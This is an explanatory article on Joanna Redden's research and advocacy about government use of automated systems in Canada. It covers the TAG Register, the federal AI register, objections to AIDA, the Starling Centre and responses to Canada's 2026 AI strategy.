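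A register would have helped most in a case like Hackney's, where families did not know the system existed. New Zealand offers some evidence that openness works. Its government published a model for predicting child abuse, and academics criticised the model's accuracy and its focus on poor families. In 2015 a new minister stopped the project before it went into use. A register would have done less about robodebt, which was notorious for years before it ended. The recommendation that agencies publish their assessment of whether a system is legal fits that case better. Ministers would have found it harder to ignore their lawyers' doubts if those doubts had been public.

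The researchers accepted that better use of data could improve public services, and they wrote that they did not want to discourage innovation. But they wanted governments to prove that a system was safe and effective before using it, and to let the public rule out some uses altogether. These positions are compatible, just as drug trials are compatible with new medicines, but the rules would stop some projects, and might have stopped Hackney's before it sent monthly lists to social workers.

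## Western University: a register of government AI, a research centre and policy campaigns

In 2020 Western University's Faculty of Information and Media Studies announced that it was hiring Redden and Luke Stark, a media historian then at Microsoft Research in Montréal, as assistant professors. Redden kept her role in the Data Justice Lab when she left Cardiff.

Western University's expertise page lists Redden as Professor, but the biography on the same page calls her an associate professor. She signed a public letter as an associate professor in October 2025, so the most likely explanation is that she was promoted recently and the biography is out of date.

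In 2021 she joined a six-year, C$1.65 million programme to train students in the responsible use of AI (Yin, 2021, *Major funding secured for responsible-use AI program*). She and James Curran of Goldsmiths wrote *Understanding Media* (2024), a general guide to contemporary media.

### The TAG Register

Redden called for public registers in 2022 and then helped to build one for Canada. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had already published a list of 41 algorithms used by the British government, according to its *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). The charity worked with Redden's team on a Canadian version, the Canadian Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) Register, which came out in April 2024. Redden developed it with Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300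 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024).

Over two years, the team used news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests to find 303 automated tools, 95 percent of them in federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. That percentage is weak evidence of which level of government uses the most AI. Documents tabled in Parliament mainly concern federal bodies, while provinces and cities run most welfare, child protection and policing, so the register probably misses many of their systems.

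The total also includes experiments and projects that had ended. The defence department tried software that shortlisted job candidates and assessed their personalities, but stopped in March 2021. The Public Health Agency dropped a project that looked for warning signs of suicide on social media. Other trials became permanent, including two from 2018 that help immigration officers sort visa applications. The immigration department said its systems could find an applicant eligible but could not refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. This is a useful safeguard, though an applicant whom the software wrongly passes over might still wait longer for a decision.

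The team often had little information to work with, as the entry on postal X-rays shows. According to a parliamentary document from January 2023, the Canada Border Services Agency was developing an algorithm to detect guns and gun parts in the mail. When The Canadian Press asked for an update, the agency replied that it was "closely following the development" of such algorithms and would not disclose details that might make them ineffective. This reply left it unclear whether the agency was still developing an algorithm of its own.

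The software's error rate, which would largely determine whether it was useful, isn't public either. To use invented figures, suppose the agency scans a million parcels, 100 of which contain gun parts, and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Officers would have to check about 10,000 harmless parcels to find at most 100 with gun parts. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in a benefits system, because smugglers could exploit knowledge of what the software misses. But they would learn little from knowing whether the project was still running.

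The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, requires agencies to assess how certain systems could affect people's rights and to publish the results. By April 2024 there were 18 of these assessments, while Redden's team had found almost 290 federal tools. A spokesperson for the Treasury Board, which oversees the directive, said the rules were "specifically focused on uses of AI with direct impact on individuals or businesses".

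This answer is reasonable for some entries, such as software that spots marine mammals in aerial photographs. It is less clearly reasonable for others. The bankruptcy regulator uses AI to flag filings from people who may have broken the rules, and analysts then check them. The gap between 18 and 290 does not prove that agencies were ignoring the directive. Proving that would first require a count of the tools that directly affect people, and the public information is often not detailed enough to make one.

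Redden and Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montréal, explained the purpose of the register in an article for The Conversation, *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. They wanted more debate about which systems governments should use, and wanted to show how little information was available. They proposed that an independent public authority with its own resources maintain a register. Independence would help, since an agency with a doubtful system has little reason to describe it fully. But the authority would need the power to demand answers, or it would meet the same refusals as Redden's team.

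### The government's own register

In 2025 Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official, said the Canadian government had no "full and complete list" of its AI projects, according to Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects*. On 28 November that year, the government published its first attempt at such a list, covering over 400 systems in 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

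There is no good evidence that Redden caused this. Global News mentioned her database only as an earlier attempt to collect the information. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records that officials studied good practice from research and from other jurisdictions, but it names no researcher. The government also had its own practical reason, to stop several departments from building the same tool.

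The official register resembles Redden's in its sources. According to the Government of Canada (2025), officials compiled it from existing material, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. So even the government relied partly on information it had gathered because other people asked for it. Some entries are incomplete as a result.

The official list has 409 entries and Redden's had 303, but the difference does not measure growth in the use of AI because the lists had different scopes. Redden's team included a few tools from outside the federal government, while officials left out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

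The law professor Teresa Scassa welcomed the project in *Canada's proposed AI Register* and described what each entry covers, including the system's purpose, developer, data sources and whether it is in development, in use or retired. Knowing a system's status would answer one of the main questions about the X-ray project. Scassa also wanted links to impact assessments, details of human oversight and evidence of how well each system works. She accepted that some security systems should stay off the list, but thought the public had a strong interest in knowing about facial recognition and predictive policing.

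In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were internal tools meant to make government more efficient. This gives some support to the Treasury Board's earlier reply. But an internal tool can affect the public, for example when an immigration officer uses one to sort applications.

They also coded the descriptions for information about staff judgement, training and uncertainty, and found that it was mostly missing. A reader can learn that a tool flags cases without learning whether staff may overrule it or how often it is wrong. The team concluded that the register offered "visibility without contestability", meaning people could see a system but not challenge it. This fits Redden's concerns, though the evidence has limits. One researcher did the initial coding and discussed it with the others, but the team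 did not measure agreement between coders, which Redden had done in her thesis. They also studied the descriptions, not the systems, so some departments may have safeguards that their descriptions leave out.

The government had committed to publishing how each model was trained and what officials had done about bias, according to Open Government Partnership's *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register*. Scassa's account of the fields in the first version includes neither. A second version, incorporating public feedback, is due by the end of 2026, but the Government of Canada recorded in December 2025 that work on it had not started.

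### Objections to AIDA

While Redden's team was compiling its register, Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27. The act would have created obligations for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in employment. Redden's main objection was that it would mostly not apply to government. She told The Canadian Press that the number of tools her team had found "demonstrates what a problem that is".

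The 2019 directive already covered some federal agencies' systems, but it is a policy that the government sets for itself, and ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. Redden and McKelvey also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order then in force both applied to government uses of AI. Canadian public sector unions wanted AIDA to cover government uses too.

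They also criticised the government's priorities in their article. The prime minister had just announced C$2.4 billion for AI, but only 4 percent, about C$96 million, was for dealing with its social effects. They thought that consultation had been "largely theatrical" and that AIDA had neglected Indigenous rights and the environment.

On 24 April 2024 Redden signed a joint letter asking the industry minister to separate AIDA from the rest of the bill, withdraw it and consult the public before bringing back a new version. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) lists Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section, the Response Marketing Association and the Firearms Institute for Rational Education among the other signatories. The signatories all considered the consultation inadequate, but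 wrote that their "substantive concerns with AIDA vary", so the marketing association and the human rights group, for example, could have wanted opposite changes.

The letter is therefore poor evidence of what Redden wanted the new bill to contain. Her article with McKelvey is better evidence, because in it they demand consultation and redrafting in almost the same words and make clear that they wanted the law to cover government. Bill C-27 later expired, which stopped AIDA without giving them the improved version they had asked for.

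### The Starling Centre and the debate about generative AI

In October 2024 Redden, Stark and two other professors in the faculty, Alissa Centivany and Alison Hearn, launched the faculty's first research centre, the Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies. According to Western News, the idea came from Big Data at the Margins, a series of talks and panels the four had worked on together. They run the centre as equals and named it after the way starlings flock to protect one another.

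The centre studies how digital technologies affect the people who use them and tries to get its findings to communities and policymakers. The TAG Register, an early project, came out six months before the centre's official launch. At the launch, the journalist Desmond Cole spoke about facial recognition and surveillance in Canadian policing, and visitors to a free exhibition could learn to control their personal data. The Cardiff research on participation had found that such learning does not necessarily lead people to act, so the centre's policy work may matter more.

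Redden also returned to her old subject, public debate, by editing a journal issue on generative AI with Stark, McKelvey and the sociologist Jonathan Roberge. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, the issue's introduction, argue that public discussion of AI usually takes one of four forms:

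- hype, which treats each new system as a revolution
- scandal, which concentrates on a particular outrage
- inevitability, which assumes that AI will spread whatever the public thinks
- silence, where an aspect of AI seems too uncontroversial to report

They think all four discourage people from believing they have a choice. They also think product launches add to the problem, because a company invites millions of people to try a system after deciding what to build. Carole Pateman would probably have called this pseudo participation.

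Hype can also be negative. The four use "criti-hype", a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, for alarming criticism that often lacks history or specifics. They connect it with a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments. They say the letter shaped months of news coverage and turned attention towards "AI doomsday theory". They do think AI causes harm, and their examples include lower wages for workers threatened with replacement, new fossil fuel power plants and the spread of unreliable material online.

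Their four categories are useful, but the essay has no sample of articles or coding scheme like those in Redden's thesis, so it cannot show how common each is. They also do not examine the arguments in the pause letter. Their complaint is mainly about the letter's effect on public debate, and it could be right even if the dangers were real.

Redden does not appear to have stated her own view on whether AI could cause human extinction, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The closest passages, both in co-written work, are the remarks on doomsday theory and a mention in her article with McKelvey of "vague existential risks" as one of the things the 2024 budget money was for. Neither includes an estimate of how likely such a disaster is.

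### Rejecting a 30-day consultation

In October 2025 the government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy, in what it called a "national sprint". Redden, about 40 organisations and more than 100 other people signed a letter refusing to take part, according to the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. They wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rewrite a survey they considered biased towards business, and add human rights experts to its AI task force.

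The letter also lists many harms, including false accusations of welfare fraud, deepfakes and data centres' water use. The signatories warned that they might not agree on every point, so Redden's signature shows that she rejected the consultation, but not that she endorsed every item on the list.

Civil society groups then ran their own People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. It received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The government received more than 11,300 responses to its own consultation and 32 reports from its task force, according to *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* by ISED, the industry department.

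The government clearly reached more people, but that does not resolve the complaint that its survey asked leading questions, since more responses do not make a question less leading. The alternative was too small to show what Canadians in general wanted, even if some submissions came from groups with many members.

### How fast to adopt AI

The Killam fellowship that Redden won in March 2026 frees her from teaching and administration so that she can study how government AI affects people, especially those in marginalised communities. She also plans to work with community organisers and policymakers to give the public more say in whether and how governments use it. In FIMS News' *Joanna Redden awarded a 2026 Dorothy Killam Fellowship*, she said that AI systems are being released "too quickly without adequate oversight". She told Western News that people have too few ways to get redress, and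 that she wanted investigation and enforcement to begin before harm occurs.

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's national AI strategy, AI for All, with more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). His office argued in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) that Canada was among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, and that this could drive talent abroad and leave important technology under foreign control. The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 and to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, according to ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

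The government also expects AI to make public services faster and reduce the time staff spend on routine work. If software can safely shorten the wait for a benefit, each extra month of consultation makes people wait longer. This argument against delay is strongest for low-risk tools, such as the translation system that federal departments have begun to share, and weaker for software that helps decide who gets a benefit, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay rent.

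Officials have been less confident than ministers that AI will save money. Stephen Burt, the government's chief data officer, said in 2025 that the government was still working out what savings AI would deliver. At the time, the finance minister was asking colleagues to find cuts of 15 percent in programme spending. Redden had seen English councils adopt data systems under similar pressure to cut spending.

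The strategy partly addresses its critics' concerns. It promises modern privacy and online safety laws, and ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls trust the "north star" of the plan. Redden does not appear to have published a response, but her earlier work suggests where she and the government differ. Carney's office warned that slow adoption could undermine public trust. Redden and McKelvey had argued in 2024 that trust suffered because governments went ahead without listening to people's concerns. They noted that Canadians had some of the lowest trust in AI in the world, although Canada had been one of the first countries with a national AI strategy. That is a good reason to doubt that another strategy will be enough, but it does not show that more consultation would have made people trust AI.
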